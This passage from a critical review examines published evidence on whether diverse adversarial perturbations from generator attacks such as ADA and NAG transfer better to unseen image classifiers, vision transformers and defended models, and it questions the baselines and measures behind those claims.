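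The baselines do not include translation-invariant attacks, which are designed to fool defended models by finding perturbations that also work on shifted copies of the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested one that also uses DIM's random resizing. With the same surrogate, it fooled the ensemble-trained classifier 48.1% of the time, compared with 38.7% for ADA. On the adversarially trained Inception-v3, it reached only 50.4%. The two sets of experiments don't match exactly, since FIA scored 54.9% on that classifier in Wang, Guo and colleagues' tests and 63.5% in Kim and colleagues'. Even so, ADA's lead on defended models may depend on the choice of baselines.

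### Changing only the diversity loss

A fairer test of variety keeps the generator the same and changes only the weight of the diversity loss. Kim and colleagues did this with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, holding the attention loss weight at 10 and trying diversity loss weights of 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

They report that the diversity loss generally improved transfer and that a weight of 1,000 worked best. Success fell at 10,000, which they attribute to the generator no longer disrupting the features enough. On Inception-v4, however, a weight of 100 worked better than 1,000, while success on the less similar models was much lower. They conclude that a generator with too little variety overfits to features that Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 share.

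This is the pattern their claim predicts. At a weight of 0, the generator still receives a random code but gets no reward for using it, so the sweep separates the effect of the diversity loss from that of random input. The architecture, training images and other two losses stay the same, unlike in any comparison with FIA. Kim and colleagues don't say how many codes they drew for each test image. If they drew only one, the improvement can only come from a better search during training.

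But the sweep covers only one surrogate and appears only as a plot, without printed values or error bars. It also measures success on the same classifiers as the main table. Kim and colleagues mention no separate models for choosing the weights, so their settings may suit these "unseen" models particularly well, whereas the baselines used the settings recommended in their own papers.

The diversity loss also does more than reward variety. Write A(x) for the attention map of the clean image and A(x′₁) and A(x′₂) for the maps after two perturbations. The triangle inequality gives

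‖A(x′₁) − A(x′₂)‖ ≤ ‖A(x′₁) − A(x)‖ + ‖A(x′₂) − A(x)‖

The left side is the numerator of the diversity loss, and the right side is the sum of the attention losses for the two codes. If two perturbations have very different effects, at least one must strongly disturb the attention map. A higher diversity weight therefore also pushes the generator to disturb the attention map more strongly.

That push could be large. Two random codes are about 5.6 apart by the earlier estimate, so a diversity weight of 1,000 amounts to roughly 180 per unit of difference between the two maps, compared with a weight of 10 for the attention loss. Part of the improvement in the sweep might therefore come from disturbing the attention more, with variety as a side effect.

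A second sweep provides some evidence against this. Kim and colleagues held the diversity weight at 1,000 and varied the attention weight from 0 to 1,000. Success peaked at an attention weight of 10, so more pressure on the attention map did not help. But the best attention weight might be higher without the diversity loss, and they do not report trying other weights in that case. The generator without the diversity loss may therefore have had an attention weight that suited only the generator with it.

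The second sweep also weakens the paper's explanation of the result on Inception-v4. Lowering the attention weight from 10 to 1 raised success on Inception-v4 and reduced it on the other unseen models, just as lowering the diversity weight did. Too little variety is therefore not the only possible cause of overfitting to similar models.

### Variety in pixels, features or attention

Kim and colleagues also changed what the diversity loss compares, this time with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. One version of the loss rewarded differences between the pixels of two perturbed images, and another rewarded differences between their features. In a separate test, they still compared attention maps but removed the step that gives every channel the same magnitude. The table gives percentage success rates on the unseen models.

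| Version of the attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2 | VGG-16 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety in pixels | 76.3 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 88.2 | 74.8 |
| Variety in features | 76.5 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 88.4 | 82.5 |
| Variety in attention maps | 85.2 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 89.4 | 85.9 |
| Variety in attention maps, channels not normalised | 79.3 | 87.2 | 72.0 | 88.9 | 82.9 |

With variety measured in pixels, the combined rate is 74.8%, the same as FIA's for this surrogate, even though the attack still has a trained generator, random codes, an attention loss and a diversity loss. This version did beat FIA on three of the four individual models. The further gains came from measuring variety in something closer to the classifier's decision, which supports the version of the claim that concerns varied features.

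The size of the gains is less certain. Pixel distances and distances between normalised attention maps are on different scales, and Kim and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the weight of 1,000 for each version. If they kept it, it may have been a poor choice for the pixel version. The comparison also doesn't include a generator trained without a diversity loss, so we can't tell whether variety in pixels helped, hurt or made no difference.

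Unlike NAG's diversity loss, none of the versions compares class probabilities. A version that did would have tested most directly whether rewarding different labels improves transfer.

Normalising the channels raised the combined rate from 82.9% to 85.9%, with a gain of 8.7 points on ResNet-v2 but only 0.5 on VGG-16. Kim and colleagues say normalisation made the disturbances more diverse. But the attention loss uses the normalised maps as well as the diversity loss, so the generator may have learned to disturb more channels with every perturbation, which could also help a generator that always returned the same perturbation.

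The full attack's success rate on Inception-v3 is 85.2% in these tests but 82.5% in the main comparison, although the surrogate is the same and all the other shared figures agree. The swapped digits suggest a typing error, but Kim's master's thesis, which repeats both tables, contains the same mismatch. ADA wins 13 of the 16 main comparisons with either figure. Its lead over FIA for this surrogate and target is 3.6 points instead of 0.9 if 85.2% is correct, while the advantage of attention over features on Inception-v3 is 6.0 points instead of 8.7 if 82.5% is correct.

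### Distances between features

To show the effect of variety, Kim and colleagues compared the features of perturbed images with those of the original, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-v2 as the unseen model. FIA moved the features further on the surrogate, by an average of 0.978 compared with 0.859 for ADA, but ADA moved them further on the unseen model, by 0.963 compared with 0.693 for FIA.

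The attack that did more damage to the surrogate did less damage to the unseen model, as the overfitting account predicts. However, this result comes from a single pair of models, and it is one of the pairs on which ADA did best, with a lead of 13.1 points in the main table. The distances also don't measure variety, because a generator that always moved the features to the same distant point would have the same average distance as one that moved them equally far in many directions.

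The evidence for variety is the accompanying plot, in which FIA's perturbed images form a dense cluster and ADA's are spread out. Kim and colleagues give no number for the spread. FIA's cluster is unsurprising because the attack averages over 30 random masks, which reduces the random variation to less than a fifth of what a single mask would cause. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that success tended to rise with the number of masks before levelling off. Adding masks should also make repeated runs more alike, so better transfer is compatible with less variety between runs, at least for this attack.

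### Varied perturbations as training data

Kim and colleagues also tested variety indirectly, by training classifiers on the perturbations. They reasoned that if the diversity loss makes the perturbations more varied, a classifier trained on them should resist a wider range of attacks. They trained Inception-v3 on Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes, using 7,332 images for training and 1,349 for testing. This is their only experiment with numerical results both with and without the diversity loss. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

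| Perturbations during training | FGSM | Basic iterative method | PGD | ADA | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.51 | 2.89 | 2.59 | 4.45 | 91.85 |
| FGSM | 82.25 | 81.02 | 83.99 | 83.77 | 79.24 |
| PGD | 84.73 | 85.62 | 85.54 | 85.10 | 85.84 |
| Generator without diversity loss | 80.80 | 85.62 | 86.66 | 86.95 | 89.18 |
| Generator with diversity loss | 85.92 | 88.21 | 89.25 | 89.62 | 90.88 |

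The diversity loss improved accuracy under all four attacks, by 3.24 points on average. Without it, training with the generator gave about the same average accuracy on attacked images as PGD training did (85.0% and 85.2%).

However, the attacks in this test were weak. Kim and colleagues made all the test perturbations on the undefended classifier, so every defended classifier was an unseen model. The classifier trained on FGSM was more accurate on images attacked with PGD than on clean ones. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, where PGD could use the defended network's own gradients, training on FGSM gave almost no protection. The Caltech101 results show how well the defended classifiers resist perturbations made for another model. An attacker who could inspect these classifiers would probably do much better.

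Part of the 3.24 points reflects better accuracy in general, since the diversity loss also raised accuracy on clean images by 1.7 points. Compared with each classifier's own clean accuracy, the attacks lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on average without the diversity loss and 2.6 points with it. The 1.6-point difference still favours the diversity loss, but it amounts to about 21 of the 1,349 test images, again without repeated runs. Because the classifiers were learning to resist perturbations, the result doesn't show whether the same variety helps an attacker.

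### Wrong labels

Kim's thesis explicitly makes the stronger claim that the attack produces perturbations that each lead to a different wrong label, and that exploring varied features in this way improves the chance of transfer. The only evidence for variety in the labels is the example photograph described earlier. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports label counts for the 1,000 test images. The project page of Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022) repeats the main table and adds no experiments.

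An experimenter could measure label diversity by drawing ten codes for each test image and counting the different wrong labels each unseen model gives. Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022), in *Attentive Diversity Attack (ADA)*, provide their code and trained weights, so measuring the published attack would require no new training. To find out whether label diversity correlates with transfer, the experimenter would also have to train the generator at the other diversity weights and compare the label counts with the success rates. Kim and colleagues report success rates for their sweep of these weights, but not label counts.

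## Does a wider range of wrong labels go with better transfer?

Since Kim and colleagues published no label counts, the main evidence on wrong labels comes from NAG, whose diversity loss rewards varied predictions. Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate generator against each of seven ImageNet networks and tested its perturbations on all seven. They compared these with the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who had published fooling rates for six of the networks at the same perturbation budget of 10.

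NAG's mean fooling rate was 65.68%, compared with 57.66% for the older method. These means include the surrogates, on which both methods did well, and NAG's mean also includes ResNet-50, for which there are no older figures. Both methods were tested on 30 pairs of surrogate and unseen network, where NAG averaged 62.6% and the older method 52.3%, a lead of about ten points. On the six surrogates, the lead was only four points (88.3% to 84.3%). NAG did better on 28 of the 30 pairs. Both exceptions had VGG-16 as the surrogate, and when the unseen network was ResNet-152, NAG trailed by nine points.

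Perturbations from some random codes transferred much better than those from others. From VGG-F to VGG-16, for example, the mean over ten codes was 52.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points.

### Three methods on one surrogate

NAG also had the wider label spread on VGG-F, with 257 labels to the older method's 173. For a third point of comparison, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, trained a related generator of universal perturbations without photographs. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the surrogate assigned the image to a chosen class with high confidence. They made ten such images for each of the 1,000 classes and used them in place of NAG's 10,000 training photographs. The generator and both losses are nearly the same as NAG's, and the label spread on VGG-F was 212.

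The table compares the three methods with VGG-F as the surrogate. The last column is a simple average of the published fooling rates on the five unseen networks common to all three: CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

| Method | Label spread on VGG-F | Fooling rate on VGG-F | Average fooling rate on five unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 173 | 93.7% | 50.4% |
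| Data-free generator | 212 | 92.4% | 54.2% |
| NAG | 257 | 94.1% | 60.3% |

Transfer rises with the number of labels while success on the surrogate stays within two points, as we would expect if the stronger version of Kim and colleagues' claim were true. But three methods would fall into the same order on both measures by chance one time in six, and the order does not hold on every network. The data-free generator had 39 more labels than the older perturbations but did worse on CaffeNet (70.1% against 71.8%) and ResNet-152 (43.2% against 47.4%). NAG had 84 more labels than the older perturbations but beat them by only 0.3 points on ResNet-152.

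The methods also differ in more than their labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used no generator and a different objective. The two generators are more alike, but one was trained on photographs and the other on artificial images, which could separately affect the range of wrong labels and how well the attacks transfer.

Transfer depends on the training data and the number of surrogates. When Mopuri and colleagues increased the number of training photographs from 1,000 to 50,000, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, NAG's fooling rate on ResNet-152 rose from 62% to 91%, and its average on three unseen networks rose from 39% to 67%. A generator trained against four networks fooled three others 76.4% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the best generator trained against one of the four. Neither change involved the form of the diversity loss, and the 28-point gain on unseen networks from extra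 photographs is nearly three times the ten-point gap in the table. Mopuri and colleagues published no label counts for these tests, so we can't tell whether label spread grew along with transfer.

### More weight on diversity

One of NAG's experiments is closer to a controlled test. Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, varying only the weight of the diversity loss.

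| Weight of the diversity loss | Label spread on ResNet-50 | Fooling rate on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 253 | 89.0% |
| 1 | 315 | 86.6% |
| 10 | 348 | 76.3% |

The success rate fell as the number of wrong labels rose, by 2.4 percentage points over the first 62 extra labels and by another 10.4 over the next 33. Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the drop, because when Mopuri and colleagues repeated NAG's training ten times on VGG-F, the fooling rate had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

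This contradicts the idea that a wider label spread always makes an attack stronger, but it is not direct evidence about transfer, because all three fooling rates are for the surrogate. Success on the surrogate can be a misleading guide to transfer, as the earlier comparison of FGSM and I-FGSM showed. Based on tests on Inception networks, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests that surrogate success and transfer may even be inversely related.

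In NAG's results, higher success on the surrogate sometimes goes with better transfer and sometimes with worse. Training on more photographs raised success on both the surrogate and unseen networks. But the generator trained against CaffeNet had the highest success on its own surrogate (96.4%) and averaged only 58.7% on the other six networks, while the one trained against VGG-19 reached 83.8% on its surrogate and averaged 70.8% on the others. A ten-point drop on ResNet-50 could therefore accompany either better or worse transfer.

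If transfer did improve as success on ResNet-50 fell, the result would fit Kim and colleagues' account of overfitting. They measured transfer in their own weight sweep, but not labels. Labels were measured in NAG's sweep, and testing its three generators on the other six networks would add the missing transfer results.

### What label spread measures

Label spread is also a flawed measure of variety. For NAG on VGG-F, Mopuri and colleagues took ten perturbations, counted how often each label appeared across the 50,000 test images, and averaged the ten counts. These averages do not show how many different labels any one image received, so label spread can be high even when label diversity is one.

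It is also unclear whether the older method's 173 labels came from a single perturbation or from several. If they came from one, that method was at a disadvantage, because pooling perturbations that favour different labels widens the range of labels. The disadvantage may be small, because Mopuri and colleagues found that the older method's perturbations looked very similar.

It is also unclear whether the count includes images that the perturbation failed to fool. If it does, those images would add many labels to the count, because the test set covers all 1,000 classes. A weaker attack would then look more varied because it failed more often.

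The published figures suggest that Mopuri and colleagues left the unfooled images out of the label count. With a weight of 10, the perturbations did not fool ResNet-50 on 23.7% of the images. If those images were included and spread evenly over 1,000 labels, every label would account for at least 0.0237% of all predictions. The labels outside the count account for 5% of predictions in total, so there could be at most about 210 of them (5 ÷ 0.0237). The label spread would then be at least 790, but the published figure is 348. For the count to be that low with the unfooled images included, those images would have to be concentrated in a small number of classes.

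Even a count restricted to fooled images can favour a weaker attack. Universal perturbations tend to push many different photographs towards a few popular labels. For NAG on VGG-F, the five most common were "jigsaw puzzle", "maypole", "otter", "dome" and "electric fan", which are unrelated to most of the photographs. A weaker attack may move more images only to a neighbouring class, which differs from image to image. The next table shows the effect for two invented attacks on 1,000 photographs, each of a different class.

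| | Stronger attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images fooled | 900 | 700 |
| Fooled images that land on 20 popular labels | 600 | 300 |
| Fooled images that land on a neighbouring class, different for each image | 300 | 400 |
| Labels that make up 95% of the wrong predictions | 275 | 385 |

The weaker attack has 110 more labels, although it relies on the same 20 popular ones. The same thing could have happened in NAG's sweep, where label spread rose as the fooling rate fell. To rule it out, you would need to know how many of the wrong labels were close to the original class.

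### Where transferred images land

Ozbulak and colleagues collected that kind of information for attacks on single images. In their successful transfers, 71% of the wrong labels were among the five classes that the unseen network had ranked highest for the clean image, and about 60% were among the top three. Four of the top five classes are wrong labels, so a label picked at random from the 999 wrong ones would be among them 0.4% of the time.

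The figure was similar for both attacks, at 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tries to keep the perturbation small. Ozbulak and colleagues had aimed both attacks at a chosen class. Unless the chosen classes were themselves near neighbours, the label the unseen network gave depended more on the original photograph than on the chosen class.

They also used ImageNet's class hierarchy to check how often the wrong label stayed in the same family. The last column of the table gives the share expected if wrong labels were random, calculated from the number of classes in each family.

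| Family | Classes | Wrong label in the same family | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Cats | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% |

Wrong labels for animals fall in the same family as the true label more often than those for manufactured objects do, perhaps because two kinds of snake look more alike than a television and a microphone. But the rate is far above chance for every family in the table.

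If most successful transfers for an image end on one of four labels, ten successful draws will often repeat a label, so an attack is likely to show limited label diversity for that image on an unseen network. Across many images, the same tendency produces many different labels, because a photograph of a cobra and one of a violin have different neighbours. Hundreds of wrong labels on an unseen network are therefore not evidence that an attack explores different weaknesses.

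These findings may not fully apply to NAG, since the popular labels on VGG-F are clearly not neighbours of most images. However, Mopuri and colleagues measured label spread only on the surrogate, and the same perturbations may produce more ordinary confusions on other networks.

### Do two networks make the same mistake?

Label counts from a surrogate would be more useful if unseen networks tended to give the same wrong labels. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using three ten-class datasets of small images. They kept only images that the surrogate and the unseen network both classified correctly before perturbation and that fooled the surrogate afterwards. If the surrogate mistook a cat for a dog, the unseen network could still label it "cat", make the same mistake, or make a different one, such as "frog".

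Most of the images that fooled the unseen network caused the same mistake as in the surrogate, meaning that both networks chose the same wrong label. With ten classes, random wrong labels would agree only one time in nine. Waseda and colleagues also compared unseen networks that were more or less similar to the surrogate, and found that the share of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the total share of fooled images.

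That correlation is less striking than it looks, because same mistakes are part of the total. Suppose three unseen networks make the same mistake on 70%, 50% and 20% of the images and a different mistake on 10%, 12% and 11%. The totals are 80%, 62% and 31%, and their correlation with the same mistakes is above 0.99. The finding means that similar networks share more mistakes, while different mistakes account for little of the variation in the total. The comparison is between unseen networks, not attacks, so it doesn't show that an attack with fewer labels transfers better.

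However, different mistakes never disappeared, even between two networks that had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only in the randomness of their training, such as the order of the images. A one-step attack aimed at random classes caused different mistakes on about 20% of the images in one dataset. Stronger perturbations caused more identical mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

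Models have little room to disagree when there are only ten classes. A supplement to the conference version, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), repeats the test on photographs of 100 kinds of aircraft, where random labels would agree about 1% of the time. Untargeted attacks still caused the same mistake at a high rate, and when the mistakes differed after a one-step attack, the wrong labels tended to be aircraft from one manufacturer. Attacks aimed at a random aircraft type did worse, with only 6% to 10% of the fooled images causing the same mistake when transferred from ResNet-18 to VGG-16.

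This fits the results on ImageNet. Networks often predict the same wrong label when an attack can aim for whichever label is easiest to reach, usually a similar class. They do so much less often when the attacker picks a distant class. A loss that rewards label diversity may push a generator towards those distant labels, which are the least likely to transfer from the surrogate to other models.

Waseda and colleagues explain both kinds of mistake through "non-robust features", patterns that help a network recognise a class but mean nothing to a person. A perturbation might add some patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs. Two networks make the same mistake if they rely on the same patterns, but may not if they weigh the patterns differently.

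To test this, they added together the gradients from two networks to make perturbations that pushed each network towards a different label. With ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 95.4% of the images produced both intended labels. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, using one set of intended labels or the other, and tested them on ordinary photographs.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy of a new ResNet-18 | Accuracy of a new VGG-16 |
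|---|---|---|
| The labels intended for the original ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| The labels intended for the original VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Three of the four networks learned something about the classes from images that a person would call mislabelled, so the perturbations contained patterns typical of both intended classes. But the new ResNet-18 learned nothing useful from the patterns meant for VGG-16.

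One perturbation can therefore cause different wrong labels on two networks because the networks differ. For a generator, comparing labels draw by draw would be more informative. If ten codes gave ten wrong labels on the surrogate and the same ten on an unseen network, the perturbations would probably be exploiting ten weaknesses that both networks share. Ten labels that appear only on the surrogate could all come from patterns that have no effect on other networks.

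### Asking for one label

Another way to test whether label spread matters is to make it as narrow as possible by aiming for a single label. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained universal attacks on ImageNet networks both with and without a target label. They used eight target labels, one at a time, and reported how often the targeted attacks changed the prediction at all, so the results can be compared with those of the untargeted attacks.

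The table shows their fooling rates averaged over three unseen networks (DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18). "Single" means one perturbation for all images, and "generator" means a network that takes the image as input. The margin loss compares one class's score with the highest score among the other classes.

| Surrogate | Attack | Loss | Fooling rate with any label allowed | Fooling rate with one label requested | Images given the requested label |
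|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Single | Cross-entropy | 56.3% | 48.0% | 8.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Single | Margin | 53.6% | 47.7% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Generator | Cross-entropy | 74.9% | 59.9% | 12.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Generator | Margin | 73.1% | 61.3% | 21.5% |
| VGG-19 | Single | Cross-entropy | 41.2% | 38.6% | 0.7% |
| VGG-19 | Single | Margin | 33.0% | 39.5% | 0.8% |
| VGG-19 | Generator | Cross-entropy | 48.7% | 44.2% | 1.5% |
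| VGG-19 | Generator | Margin | 33.4% | 42.9% | 0.7% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, requesting one label reduced transfer by 6 to 15 points. With VGG-19, it reduced transfer slightly under cross-entropy but raised it by 6 and 10 points under the margin loss. An attack can therefore transfer relatively well even when it produces a narrow range of wrong labels on the surrogate.

The requested labels rarely transferred, as in Liu and colleagues' tests on single images. The single perturbation made on VGG-19 with cross-entropy gave the requested label to 78% of the images on VGG-19. On the unseen networks, it changed the label of 39% of the images but gave the requested label to fewer than 1%.

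The comparison does not cleanly separate attacks that produce many wrong labels from attacks that produce one. Weng and colleagues note an earlier finding that even untargeted universal perturbations usually give most images the same label. That label can be whichever is easiest to reach, whereas a targeted attack's label is fixed in advance. Part of the untargeted attacks' advantage on ResNet-50 may therefore come from a better choice of label rather than a larger number of labels.

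## Do the gains hold in independent tests and on newer models?

Kim and colleagues compared the Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA) with five attacks that don't use a generator, and they attacked only convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues later benchmarked ADA and six other attacks that they class as generation-based on 13 models, including four vision transformers. They did not test NAG.

### ADA against its original baselines

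The number of photographs, the perturbation budget and the steps of most gradient-based attacks match those in the original experiments. The convolutional networks are ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The transformers are ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, which date from 2020 and 2021. A convolutional network builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

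The other five models are defences:

- AT is an adversarially trained network.
- HGD is a denoiser that cleans the image before classification.
- RS, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote.
- NRP is a network trained to remove perturbations.
- DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

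The table compares ADA with four of its five original baselines. The figures are average success rates in per cent, calculated from the results for individual models. They leave out ResNet-50, the surrogate for the gradient-based attacks.

| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 82.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| DIM | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
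| FIA | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |

On convolutional networks, the original result only partly holds. ADA outperforms the other four attacks in the table, beating VMI-FGSM by 17 points. But TAP, the fifth original baseline, averages 84.0%, two points more than ADA. TAP does better than ADA on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 but worse on Inception-v3.

On transformers, ADA falls behind both DIM and VMI-FGSM, and VMI-FGSM beats it on all four models. ADA's lead over FIA also shrinks, from 23 points on the convolutional networks to 7.5 on the transformers. This goes against Kim and colleagues' argument that ADA's lead grows as the unseen model becomes less like the surrogate, since transformers differ from their surrogates more than any model they tested.

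ADA does worst of the five attacks in the table against the defences. Its success rate on HGD is only 1.4%, compared with 5.9% for plain I-FGSM. The denoiser may be especially good at removing ADA's patterns, or something may have gone wrong in that test. Without HGD, ADA's average on the defences rises to 31.2%, still the lowest in the table. On the adversarially trained network, ADA's 38.4% is slightly below I-FGSM's 39.7%. The weakest attacks all score around 40% there, so that network probably mislabels many of the photographs even without an attack.

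### Which surrogate did the generator learn on?

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless they specified otherwise, and they named no other surrogate for the generation-based attacks. But ADA's results don't look like those of an attack made on ResNet-50. It fooled that network 71.7% of the time, less often than it fooled any of the other three convolutional networks. In the original experiments, it fooled its own surrogate at least 93% of the time.

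Five attacks elsewhere in the benchmark used surrogates that their developers had specially trained, so they were not made on the exact ResNet-50 that was tested. One of them, the Meta-Transfer Attack, had results similar to ADA's, with 68.7% on ResNet-50 and 89.8% on VGG-16, where ADA has 89.4%. This suggests that ADA's generator was also trained on a different network. Kim and colleagues provide trained weights with their code, and their example commands use Inception-v3 as the surrogate. But ADA fooled Inception-v3 only 75.9% of the time in the benchmark, compared with 96.1% when it was the surrogate in the original paper.

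If ResNet-50 was the surrogate, the generator was unusually weak on it, perhaps because of poor training. If the surrogate was another network, the table above compares attacks made on different surrogates, which could explain part of ADA's lead or deficit. In that case, Inception-v3 or VGG-16 might not count as unseen. The benchmark is therefore rather uncertain evidence both for ADA's lead over most of its baselines on convolutional networks and for its weakness on transformers.

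### Generators without a random code

ADA is the only one of the seven attacks that Wang and colleagues describe as varying its perturbations with a latent code. The others work as follows:

- LTP trains a generator to push the classifier's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean image.
- CDTP trains a generator on images from another domain, such as paintings or cartoons, with a loss that compares the classifier's outputs for the clean and perturbed images.
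- DSVA trains a generator to disturb the features of two transformers that learned from unlabelled images.
- GE-AdvGAN edits the gradients that train its generator, using copies of the image with altered frequencies.
- DiffAttack changes an image's representation inside a diffusion model.
- FAP concentrates the perturbation on the frequencies that matter to many models.

The next table gives all their success rates in per cent.

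| Model | LTP | CDTP | DSVA | GE-AdvGAN | DiffAttack | ADA | FAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 87.0 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 51.3 | 89.4 | 68.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 51.3 | 80.6 | 63.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 75.9 | 46.4 |
| ViT | 53.5 | 38.3 | 56.3 | 18.1 | 30.7 | 18.1 | 16.0 |
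| PiT | 69.7 | 44.6 | 36.5 | 12.1 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 26.6 |
| Visformer | 98.4 | 91.6 | 66.1 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 50.9 | 32.4 |
| Swin | 94.1 | 68.7 | 53.1 | 27.0 | 47.1 | 39.5 | 32.6 |
| AT | 41.1 | 42.1 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 45.7 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| HGD | 97.3 | 94.8 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 1.4 | 25.4 |
| RS | 29.4 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 39.7 | 27.9 | 28.6 |
| NRP | 69.8 | 70.8 | 15.3 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 32.2 | 66.9 |
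| DiffPure | 26.0 | 32.5 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 21.4 |
| Average | 75.1 | 69.6 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 44.1 | 42.9 |

ADA ranks sixth of seven on average, and would still rank sixth even if its success rate on HGD were 50%. LTP beats it on every model except DiffPure, where the two are 0.3 points apart. The gap is largest on the transformers, where LTP averages 78.9%.

LTP is the most useful comparison because, much like ADA's attention loss, it trains a generator to move the surrogate's features away from those of the clean image. LTP transfers well without a random code or a diversity loss, so neither is necessary for good transfer.

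The comparison can't show that the random code hurt ADA, though. ADA also weights the features by their importance for the true class and maximises cross-entropy, and the two attacks may have disturbed different layers. They may also have used different surrogates, training photographs and generator sizes, which Wang and colleagues leave to their public code. Only one attack uses a random code, so any of these could explain the difference.

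Wang and colleagues take ADA's results on transformers as a sign that perturbation diversity brings limited gains there. But they did not measure diversity or run ADA without its diversity loss. GE-AdvGAN, which isn't designed for varied perturbations, did even worse on transformers, averaging 23.8%. The low rates could come from something the two generators share.

Generators as a group do not beat the best gradient-based attacks either. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compared five generators, including CDTP (there called CDA), with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255. A gradient-based attack that combined several earlier techniques, including random resizing, beat all five by a wide margin. In the 2026 benchmark, LTP's average is slightly below that of MEF, the best attack in the gradient-based category.

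### Fair and unfair comparisons

Wang and colleagues found that many published gains come from weak baselines. Several newer gradient-based attacks transfer worse than VMI-FGSM. For example, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM average 36.3% and 39.9%, while VMI-FGSM averages 52.7%. Some attacks that transform the input image looked good only because their developers compared them with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker.

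ADA's original comparison has a similar gap, since it left out CDTP and LTP, which were both available before 2022. If they had been included, ADA might well not have ranked first. That wouldn't refute the claim about variety, because Kim and colleagues also compared versions of their own generator, but a stochastic generator would no longer seem to be the strongest option.

Wang and colleagues also warn against comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can often combine them. By that standard, ADA's win over FIA in the original paper and its loss to VMI-FGSM in the benchmark are both weak evidence about random codes. It is fairer to compare ADA with other generators, and fairer still to compare two versions of the same generator.

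They are also concerned about computation. Many recent attacks transfer better because they calculate more gradients, and papers seldom report how many. A generator needs most of its computation during training. Each of ADA's 125,000 weight updates used eight photographs and two codes, so about two million perturbed images passed through the surrogate. FIA calculates roughly 40 gradients per image, so it could attack 50,000 photographs with the same number of calculations. ADA takes less computation only for an attacker who has more photographs than that or uses a generator somebody else has trained.

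Differences in settings can also distort results. The benchmark's recommendations include using the newer published weights for ResNet networks, which are more robust than the old ones, and saving perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing them. Saving as PNG rounds each pixel to a whole step, which matters little with a budget of 16, but JPEG compression changes pixels more and could weaken some perturbations more than others. The size of the budget doesn't seem to explain ADA's lead over its baselines. Kim and colleagues also tested budgets of 4, 8 and 12, and ADA's combined rate was 7.7 points above FIA's on average.

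Wang and colleagues don't list unequal training data among the problems, although it matters particularly for generators. ADA's generator and the classifiers it attacked were all trained on ImageNet, and the surrogate had the same 1,000 labels as those classifiers. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out that most tests of transfer assume this kind of knowledge, which a real attacker may lack.

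A generator's training photographs may not need to come from ImageNet. Weng and colleagues trained universal attacks on ImageNet and on Microsoft COCO, a separate collection of everyday scenes, and found similar fooling rates. The number of photographs may matter more than their source, since NAG's attacks transferred much better when its developers trained it on more photographs.

### NAG outside its developers' hands

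The 2023 comparison by Weng and colleagues comes closest to an independent test of NAG, but it is still not very close to one. They list NAG among the generator-based methods but compare loss functions, testing each with both single perturbations and generators at a budget of 10, the same budget as in NAG's own experiments. This removes many of the differences that make published figures hard to compare, but it doesn't reproduce NAG's combination of a random code, a fooling loss and a diversity loss.

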